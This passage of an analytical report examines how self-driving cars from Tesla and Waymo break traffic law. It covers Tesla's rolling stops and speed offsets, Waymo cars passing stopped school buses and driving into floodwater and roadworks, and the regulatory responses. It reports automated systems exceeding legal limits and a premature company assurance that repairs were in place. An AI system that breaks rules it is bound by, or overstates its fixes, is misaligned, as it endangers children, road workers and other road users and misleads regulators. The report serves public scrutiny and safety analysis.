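But The Drive noted that the conditions protect people only if the car recognises everything on the list correctly. A full stop depends less on this, because it gives the car's sensors another second or two to find a cyclist they missed on the approach. Tesla's change saved its customers a few seconds per junction, but it replaced a simple rule with one that needed several correct judgements at once.

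Most US states require a full stop at stop signs, but NHTSA doesn't enforce state traffic law. It handles safety defects, and it treated Tesla's rolling-stop feature as one. After two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars and disabled rolling stops through a software update. This was an unusually clear specification failure, because the cars did exactly what their designers intended.

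In 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the FSD Beta software. The faults included driving straight on from turn-only lanes, failing to stop completely and speeding (Fortune, 2023).

### Driving styles and speed margins

Drivers can still choose a driving style that breaks the speed limit. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* lists Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed FSD, and the police told him he was still responsible, according to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*. A month earlier, Tesla had removed the setting that let drivers cap how far the car would exceed the limit.

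European regulators have pushed in the opposite direction. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD with a setting that let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, for the sake of safety and traffic flow. This allowed 45 km/h on a 30 km/h street. A car at 45 km/h has 2.25 times the impact energy of one at 30 km/h, because the energy rises with the square of the speed.

A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against Europe-wide approval unless Tesla changed its speed offset function, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the function was unlawful. Germany then reached a deal with Tesla to cap the offset at 10%, according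 to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the change on 3 November. The offset now returns to zero each time the car starts. The software is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

The cap applies to the limit the car recognises, which may not be the real one. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD over about 400 km in July 2026. In 30 km/h zones around Brussels, the car averaged 44 km/h, according to Emirates 24/7's *Tesla FSD misreads speed limits, exceeds 30 km/h zones and overtakes cyclists*. Its screen showed that it had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50. If the car applies a limit of 50 in a 30 km/h zone, the new cap lets it drive at 55 km/h, 83% above the real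 limit. RDW could fix the 50% margin by changing one number because the margin was a choice about the rules, but that change doesn't correct a failure to recognise the right limit.

The Flemish transport ministry, which had approved the system in Belgium, said the driver "remains 100% responsible". Tesla says its cars match the speed of surrounding traffic.

### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

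On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self Driving (FSD). The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2.88 million cars. It lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

Many of the reports concern red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on red and hit other vehicles. Some of the cars had apparently stopped completely, then set off before the light changed. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. Other reports describe cars that crossed a double yellow line, turned into oncoming lanes or tried to enter a road past wrong-way signs.

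The reports don't establish why the cars did this. A car that leaves a red light early may have mistaken another lane's green for its own. In December 2025, NHTSA sent *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, which asked for the evidence needed to settle such questions. For every crash, the agency wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the violation, showing how the car classified the signals and signs, whether those classifications were correct and matched the stored map, and what the car planned to do.

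Since the driver must obey the law whatever the software does, NHTSA is asking whether FSD acts so suddenly that even an attentive driver can't prevent the violation. Some drivers complained that they had no warning before the car moved. An unexpected lane change into oncoming traffic may leave a driver much less time to respond than the 2 to 4 seconds Uber's operator in Tempe would have had if she had been watching the road.

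Tesla was slow to answer. In January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to an extension memo from NHTSA (2026). After further extensions, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March, gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its account of the crashes. No recall, closure or move to the next stage had become public by early December 2026, so the case still appears to be at its preliminary stage. A separate NHTSA investigation into how FSD copes with poor visibility has moved to an engineering analysis.

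Outsiders may learn little about a violation, even a fatal one. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed Stephen Field, the 82-year-old driver of another car. According to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla's report to NHTSA confirms that a driver-assistance system was on. But the public version is redacted, and it is not clear whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler product.

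Tesla's Robotaxis raise the same problem, but with no driver to blame. A petition received in September 2026 alleges that they speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes for a fleet of about 1,000. The agency has not yet opened an investigation and has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to do so, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

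### Why "obey the law" is hard to program

The requirement to stop fully at a stop sign is among the clearest in traffic law, but much of the rest depends on judgement. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem using the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that US states adapt. The code tells drivers to follow at a "reasonable and prudent" distance and to stay in one lane "as nearly as practicable". A car's planning software needs a number for each. Mobileye's formula produced safe following distances from 36 to 238 metres for the same two cars at the same speed, depending on the assumptions, and the code's wording doesn't determine which distance to use.

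Courts sometimes clarify how strictly drivers must follow a traffic rule. A Texas appeal court ruled that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of a bike lane. A Florida court read a different rule strictly, holding that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb is a violation even when it is harmless. But each ruling binds only one state, and very few traffic cases reach an appeal court.

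Rules also conflict. The model code forbids stopping on a crosswalk, except when necessary to avoid other traffic. This exception sets the order of priority, so engineers can copy it into a ranking such as nuTonomy's. Conflicts between a traffic rule and somebody's safety are harder, and the code often doesn't specify which should take priority.

A driver who breaks traffic law to avoid a greater harm can raise the necessity defence, which admits the violation but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Florida requires a real and imminent danger that the driver didn't intentionally cause, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done.

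A judge or jury considers the defence after the event, but a car has to apply it in advance, within a fraction of a second, using predictions that may be wrong. The condition that the defendant did not cause the danger also makes little sense as an instruction to a planner. D'Amato and colleagues point out that a car that caused the danger should still avoid hurting anyone, even though it might lose the defence in court.

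Local custom adds to the difficulty. A lane change that drivers in one region would call cutting in may be normal, even necessary, in another. A car trained to drive politely in the first region could wait a long time for a gap in the second.

### A pedestrian on a two-lane road

D'Amato and colleagues propose four principles for programming a car. They number them from zero:

- **Principle 0.** The car keeps a strict duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
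- **Principle 1.** It may break a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no lawful action would avoid it, obeying the rule would do more harm and nobody else is put at risk.
- **Principle 2A.** Otherwise, it obeys every explicit rule.
- **Principle 2B.** Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

To apply these, the planner draws two safety boundaries around the car. The inner one marks a collision. The outer one marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, and depends on things like speed and road surface. (A third, wider boundary concerns passenger comfort.)

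In their example, a pedestrian suddenly steps out in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. To add invented figures, suppose the car is doing 15 m/s (54 km/h), the pedestrian is 12 metres ahead and the car can brake at 8 m/s² without delay. It needs about 14 metres to stop, so if it stays in its lane it will hit the pedestrian at roughly 21 km/h.

The planner first searches for a lawful way to avoid the collision while keeping a proper distance from everyone. When it finds none, it searches for a lawful path that passes closer to the pedestrian than it should. It may search for options that break a traffic rule only if that also fails. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the double line, misses the pedestrian and returns to its lane. The plan must end with the car driving legally again or safely stopped.

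If there is another car in the oncoming lane, crossing the line would bring that car inside the duty-of-care boundary, which Principle 0 forbids. The planner therefore keeps the car in its own lane and brakes as hard as possible, and the car hits the pedestrian.

This rule can forbid a swerve that would have missed both the pedestrian and the oncoming car, because its outer boundary is wider than the collision boundary. It also forbids scraping a door to avoid a serious injury, because D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however minor. They argue that software can't reliably predict how badly a crash will hurt people, and that someone uninvolved in a conflict has a right not to become part of it. Mobileye made the same choice in its fifth rule, as did nuTonomy in its split collision rule. D'Amato and colleagues concede that too large a boundary can take away an escape route.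 In their view, Mobileye's following distance is considerably longer than the legal duty requires, because Mobileye designed it to guarantee that the car avoids a collision.

The principles are more permissive about the delivery truck from the beginning of this report. If local law lets drivers cross the line to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and go around it when that is reasonably safe. If the law forbids crossing without exception, the car waits, and a developer who thinks the rule is foolish should raise it with the regulator. Tesla's rolling stops would violate Principle 2A, and so would letting a car exceed an absolute speed limit by some margin.

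### What other people expect of a driver

A driver can obey the law and avoid crashes and still drive badly. In 1899, Henry Bliss became the first person to die in a US car crash when he stepped off a New York streetcar into the path of a car squeezing past a parked truck. New York had no traffic code until 1903, so nobody had violated one.

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) uses this story to introduce "Drivership", its term for driving that meets society's expectations. Four of the seven main authors work at Waymo, which has an interest in how people define good driving. The paper distinguishes what people expect others to do from what they think others ought to do. For example, Americans expect some drivers to speed, but think drivers ought to keep to a safe speed, with the posted limit as the reference point. Drivership means meeting the second kind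 of expectation, as far as technology and physics allow.

A third kind covers behaviour that would improve traffic if it became common. After a minor motorway collision, people may expect the other driver to flee but think both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder. Researchers and police suggest that taking the next exit would often be safer still, and a car that did so would be ahead of current norms.

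Some of these expectations have no direct link to injury. Passing a pedestrian a little too closely, for example, may be rude but harmless. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues want cars to take such expectations into account, but they put safety first. A manoeuvre must be safe to qualify as Drivership, but it doesn't have to be courteous.

The framework is better at sorting expectations than at turning them into code. The paper objects that an international standard's advice to "show respect and kindness to other road users" gives engineers little practical guidance, but parts of its own proposal have the same problem. Measuring a single quality can also cause harm. If insurers charge more for hard braking, drivers may come to feel they shouldn't brake hard, even to prevent a crash.

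### Who answers for a violation

California requires manufacturers to certify that their driverless cars comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local rules, except when breaking a rule is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. This exception is wider than Principle 1 because it doesn't require an imminent collision, but it doesn't cover speeding to arrive sooner.

Until recently, Californian police had no standard way to cite a car with no driver. Assembly Bill 1777, which the state passed in 2024, lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer from 1 July 2026. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, but it matters because the department controls permits, a power it used against Cruise in 2023. Action on permits suits this kind of fault better than a fine for a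 single mistake, because a driverless car that makes an illegal turn is running the same software as the rest of the fleet.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires that, to be authorised, a car be able to drive itself "safely and legally", where legally means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This resembles the thresholds in Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks, and likewise leaves open what number is acceptable. The government must set out the safety standard in a statement of safety principles. Any draft must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

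The Act calls the person in the driving seat of an authorised car the user-in-charge. They are immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remain responsible for matters such as insurance. They also become responsible for the driving once they take over, or if they fail to take over in time after the car signals that they must. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives itself, and can be fined or lose its authorisation. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

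A "careful and competent" driver is hard to model. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe two mathematical models of such a driver that already appear in a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping. When researchers compared the models with recordings of real drivers, one generally reacted to hazards later than people did and the other reacted earlier. A company could therefore pass or fail depending on which model it had to match.

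Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, has the strictest wording of the three. A driverless car must be able to comply with the traffic rules by itself. If it can continue only by breaking one, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then suggests a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who uses data from the car to decide whether to approve the manoeuvre. At the delivery truck, a car under this law would stop, propose crossing the line and wait for the supervisor's approval.

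A person still decides when the car may depart from a rule, but this requires staff to handle the requests. At Waymo's ratio of about one agent to 43 cars, one half-minute approval per car each hour would take more than a third of each agent's time.

| Car | What the law asks of its driving | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with supervised FSD | The ordinary traffic rules | The human driver |
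| Driverless car in California | The traffic rules, except where safety requires otherwise | The manufacturer |
| Authorised self-driving car in Britain | An acceptably low risk of infractions, and the safety of a careful and competent driver | The authorised company, with a licensed operator overseeing cars that have no user-in-charge |
| Driverless car in Germany | The traffic rules, with a safe stop if it can't continue legally | The keeper for damage; the keeper, technical supervisor and manufacturer for their own duties |

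Under German law, the keeper is the person or company that runs the car, and is liable for the damage it causes even when not at fault.

### Strict compliance or a careful human's driving

D'Amato and colleagues argue for strict compliance with explicit rules. Except in emergencies, the law offers no clear defence for breaking them, even if many people do. Strict compliance would also give elected governments direct control over traffic. When a city lowers a speed limit today, it has to persuade or police thousands of drivers, but every compliant driverless car would slow down as soon as it had the new limit. If manufacturers decide which laws matter, the public loses that control without any debate. D'Amato and colleagues accept that compliant cars may travel more slowly than human drivers.

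The argument for letting a self-driving car drive like a human is that it makes the car more predictable and keeps traffic flowing. A car that keeps to the speed limit while everyone else exceeds it may attract tailgaters and risky overtaking, and one that waits for the gap recommended in driving manuals may never join a busy road. RDW cited safety and traffic flow when it allowed Tesla's speed margin, and Tesla has similarly defended its cars by saying that they match the surrounding traffic.

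Matching traffic is a poor version of this argument because it copies the average driver instead of a careful one. A careful human driver in a 30 km/h zone full of children wouldn't drive at 44 km/h just because the car ahead did. Also, as more cars match the speed around them, they increasingly match each other, and lowering the limit has less effect on any of them.

The case for using a careful human driver as the standard is much stronger where the law uses words like "practicable", which have no strict reading. D'Amato and colleagues also let the car use judgement there to keep traffic moving. Both sides agree about emergencies too, and about clear duties such as stopping for a school bus. They disagree about explicit rules that serve no purpose in a particular situation, such as stopping for a red light that is stuck at an empty junction. A careful human would eventually look both ways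 and go, while a strictly compliant car would wait until somebody fixed the light or changed the law or the car's instructions.

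## Why Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

A US school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, called a stop arm, from its left side. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, as Blad explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). State laws vary for wider and divided roads. The bus hides children who are about to cross, so drivers must wait even if they see nobody.

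In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past them while the buses' signals were still on. Unlike Tesla's rolling stops, this behavior was unintended.

### Two rules in the wrong order

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), described the fault as a conflict between two of the cars' rules. A stopping rule kept a car stationary for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. A yielding rule required the car not to impede priority vehicles, including public and school buses.

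The yielding rule makes sense in ordinary traffic, where a robotaxi blocking a city bus can delay everyone on board. But while a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

The yielding rule already existed, but the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo rolled out widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions led the software to conclude that cars were impeding priority vehicles during these stops, though the filing doesn't explain what the new method got wrong.

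Scoring plans with nuTonomy's ranked rules shows why a change to prediction could have this effect. In this simplified version, 1 means the plan breaks the rule.

| Software's judgement | Plan | Yielding rule | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car is not in the way | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Car is not in the way | Drive on | 0 | 1 |
| Car is in the way | Wait | 1 | 0 |
| Car is in the way | Drive on | 0 | 1 |

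If the software classifies the car as out of the way, waiting breaks neither rule, so the car waits regardless of which rule ranks higher. If it classifies the car as in the way, waiting breaks the yielding rule and driving past the bus breaks the other, so the car follows the higher-ranked rule. When that is the yielding rule, the car drives past the bus.

The wrong ranking could therefore remain in the software without causing trouble, as long as the two rules didn't conflict at a school bus. Someone testing the cars before August would have seen them wait correctly, and a separate test of the new prediction method might have shown that it was more accurate than the old one. A test could catch the fault only if it combined the new predictions, both rules and a stopped school bus.

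The software misjudged whether the car was in another vehicle's way, which was a recognition failure. It also ranked moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on, which was a specification failure. Correcting either failure would have stopped this behaviour. The repair in Waymo's filing reverses the ranking.

Changing the ranking is a more robust fix than restoring the old predictions, because the car will wait even if a later release makes the same prediction error. The drawback is small, since a public bus that really is stuck behind the car has to wait only until the school bus has finished. But the new ranking helps only if the car detects that the school bus's signals are on.

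### Eight weeks from the first event to the repair

The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on 22 September 2025. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, found the fault, and wrote a fix. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. The update reached the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations dated from 25 September to 14 November and said that no collisions had resulted.

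On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem, along with figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to issue a recall. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, so the recall put the defect on the public record without changing the cars.

By then, NHTSA had been investigating for almost two months. It opened its case on 17 October after a news report about a Waymo in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's announcement of the investigation, *ODI Resume* (2025), the car approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

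The Atlanta event also took place on 22 September, but it doesn't match the first event in Waymo's chronology, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and continued. Waymo's explanation was different too. The company said that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

If that is right, the Atlanta car would have passed the bus under either ranking, because the stopping rule depended on signals it couldn't detect. Better recognition might have helped. A more cautious rule might have helped too, since a stationary school bus with children getting off is good evidence that its signals are on, even when the car can't detect them.

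### The school districts' larger counts

The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all its buses. A contractor's staff review the footage, and the district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner. The district recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

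At least seven of those 19 violations are not among the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. Some may have happened before the August release reached the cars, and others may have had different causes. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by late January 2026, according to Blad, but their count began in May 2025, three months before the release. The districts counted every illegal pass they found, whatever the cause.

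In a November letter to Waymo, the Austin school district complained that the company's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week, and that five had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place (Austin ISD, 2025). In one of those five, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Tanya Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

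The five violations in the district's letter are weak evidence that the repair failed. Waymo was updating its cars until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations happened on the 14th, so all five cars may have had the old software. The five violations do show that Waymo's assurance of 5 November came too early.

Later violations are much stronger evidence. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*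 describes the video from 19 December, in which a Waymo appears to slow down without stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it.

The district recorded five violations in the eight weeks after the repair, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before it. School holidays account for part of the drop. The figures fit Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement", but cars kept passing stopped buses after the company corrected the ranking. Waymo and the district collected data on the buses' light patterns under various conditions, which suggests that recognizing the signals was one of the remaining concerns.

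### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The 12 January violation had a different cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

At about 7:55 am, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane and no median. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

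The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three others then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo contacted remote assistance with the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo followed. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus, and none crashed.

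The repaired ranking could not prevent this. It gives staying stopped top priority when a school bus has its signals on, but the agent had just told the car that the signals were off. The stopping rule therefore no longer applied, whatever its rank.

The NTSB reported that the agent wrongly answered "No", but it did not determine the probable cause or explain why the agent gave that answer and what the agent could see. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) therefore overstates the NTSB's findings. The NTSB is also investigating other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

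Even if the agent simply made a mistake, the design let a one-word answer send the car past the bus after the car had enough evidence to stop and ask. A mistaken "Yes" would have delayed an empty car a little longer, while the mistaken "No" sent it past a bus that was loading children. Waymo could require the car's own sensors to confirm a "No", or keep the car stationary until the bus pulls in its stop arms. Either rule would add some waiting, particularly when the car has mistaken an ordinary parked bus for one that is loading.

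On 3 December, nearly six weeks before this incident, NHTSA (2025) had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses. It also asked for the criteria that the software or a remote agent used to decide whether a car could proceed despite a stopped bus, and for video of any remote assistance during the earlier incidents.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a local television station in January that the company's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. He said he was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers", Blad reports.

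Human drivers set a low standard, illegally passing school buses an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States. Blad cites this survey-based figure from an association of state school transport directors. By mid-January, the Austin district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers, including the 24 to Waymo.

Judging whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than other vehicles requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus, and those totals don't include that. Waymo received roughly one in 290 of the district's citations, so its cars broke the law less often per encounter than the average vehicle only if they accounted for more than one in 290 of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. Peña's "thousands" of encounters a week covered the whole country, so that figure can't be used to work out Waymo's share in Austin.

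Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo received 24. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, since a whole fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. Many of the 98% may also have kept driving the same way without being caught again. But treating Waymo as a single driver makes some sense, because one update can correct the whole fleet.

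Waymo also makes an argument about harm in its recall filing. It accepts that driving past a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision, but points out that the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working normally. A Waymo passing a bus at low speed is probably less dangerous than a driver who passes it while looking at a phone. Still, the car can't see through the bus, and a child can appear from behind a vehicle with very little warning. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo struck a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The law requires drivers to stop so that a child's safety doesn't depend on the driver's reactions.

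### NHTSA reopens the question of the repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to investigate whether a recall of 2,895 Waymo vehicles had solved the problem. NHTSA had found that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for finishing the repair. The agency closed that investigation and will now examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

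Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

Cars with the repaired ranking went on passing school buses, since NHTSA places the "majority" of incidents after the repair. If its description of "a large number of reported incidents" is a guide, this happened in more than a handful of cases. The repair may still have had some effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that NHTSA knew of 20 incidents from the two months before the repair and 30 from the ten months after it. Most would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. The number of incidents also depends on how many cars Waymo is running and how many buses they meet.

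Waymo's reply also has gaps. A car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, as in the first event in the company's chronology. A citation usually requires a camera on the bus and a police officer who agrees that the footage shows an offence, and other districts may not check as thoroughly as Austin does. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. But Austin's cameras had been catching Waymo's cars regularly, so a long period without citations there would still be evidence of improvement.

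If the violations did stop in March, the reversed ranking of November 2025 can't fully explain why, because every affected car had already had it for about four months. A later change must have helped too, perhaps to the software or to the instructions for remote staff. Waymo has not said publicly which improvements it means.

The rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after each change, would be much more informative than a count of citations. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each of its cars had had, which is the denominator needed for that rate. Bot Mutiny reports that the document opening the recall query lists eight Austin citations but marks the total number of incidents as confidential. If NHTSA decides that the repair fell short, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

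## When a car should stop and when it should go on

A car that waits for a school bus loses only a little time, so it should clearly wait once it knows the bus's signals are on. The choice is harder in floods, roadworks and power cuts. A car that drives on may end up in a creek or among road workers, while one that stops may get hit from behind or block a fire engine. Waymo's cars made both kinds of mistake between December 2025 and November 2026.

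### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. Pope and Salazar (2026) report in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek, where it stayed for days before being recovered.

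The car had detected the danger, at least in part. The defect Waymo reported was in how its cars responded. On faster roads, they might slow down but not stop for a lane they might be unable to cross. The failure was therefore mainly one of specification. The filing doesn't explain why the cars behaved this way, but one plausible reason is that a car stopped in a fast lane in heavy rain is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

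Slowing down is a reasonable compromise near a pedestrian, because a slower impact does less harm, but it is a poor one on a flooded road, because water deep enough to float a car will carry it away at any speed.

A Waymo in Austin made the opposite mistake about two weeks later. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that it blocked a lane of North Lamar, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers got through easily in the next lane (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*).

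With penalty weights, both encounters come down to the same comparison. Let p be the probability that the water is impassable, F the points lost for driving into impassable water, and S the points lost for stopping. Stopping scores better when

p × F > S, or p > S/F

Suppose F is 10,000 and S is 100 on a quiet street. The car stops whenever the chance of impassable water is above 1%. If the designers set S at 2,000 on fast roads because of the traffic behind, the car stops there only when the chance is above 20%. A car that puts the chance at 15% would stop on the quiet street but drive into the water on the fast road. These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published how its planner decides. But the example shows how a sensible concern about stopping could produce the behaviour described in the filing.

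Lowering the threshold would prevent some cases like the one in San Antonio but cause more like the one in Austin. A better estimate of the water's depth would reduce both errors. So would spotting the flood early enough to turn onto another street, because the car would not have to choose between stopping in the lane and driving into the water.

### A repair that depends on the weather forecast

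On the day of the accident, Waymo made a first repair that narrowed the cars' operating domain without changing the driving rule. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Four days later, the company's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

This kind of repair works only if Waymo knows about the danger in time. On 20 May, a downpour and clogged drains flooded streets across Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty Waymo stopped in the water and got stuck before the National Weather Service issued a warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that on the same day, another Waymo drove a journalist, Rachael Knudsen, through flooded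 roads several times before leaving her stranded.

Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. It also paused service in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November, after one car blocked a flooded junction and another became disabled elsewhere. The company had tracked that storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). Five days later, it announced another pause before the next storms arrived, ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). A pause keeps the cars out of floodwater, but it also stops service on streets that stay dry.

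In its May letter about the recall, NHTSA (2026) said the final remedy was still being developed. No filing with a final remedy appears to have become public by early December 2026, and the November pauses suggest that Waymo was still relying mainly on limits to where and when its cars drive.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Stopping is riskier on a freeway than on a city street, but driving at speed through roadworks endangers the people working there. Waymo's report to NHTSA on this problem, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway works. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active works.

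Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding through San Francisco that month when their Waymo drove into a construction zone. Slade told CBS News that he saw signs, lights and police in the distance "and it sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

According to the filing, the Bay Area cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the works. A car that recognised the works but ranked another hazard above them made the same kind of ranking error as the cars that passed school buses. If a car didn't recognise the works, the ranking made no difference. The seven cars may not all have failed in the same way. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards, but a car trying to avoid a slow lorry could treat a gap between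 two cones as an escape route.

The repair addresses both explanations. The new software is better at recognising freeway roadworks and ranks them above other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it may already be among roadworks. Slowing is more useful there than at a flood, because it gives the car more time to react to workers. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered roadworks. It began installing the software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June.

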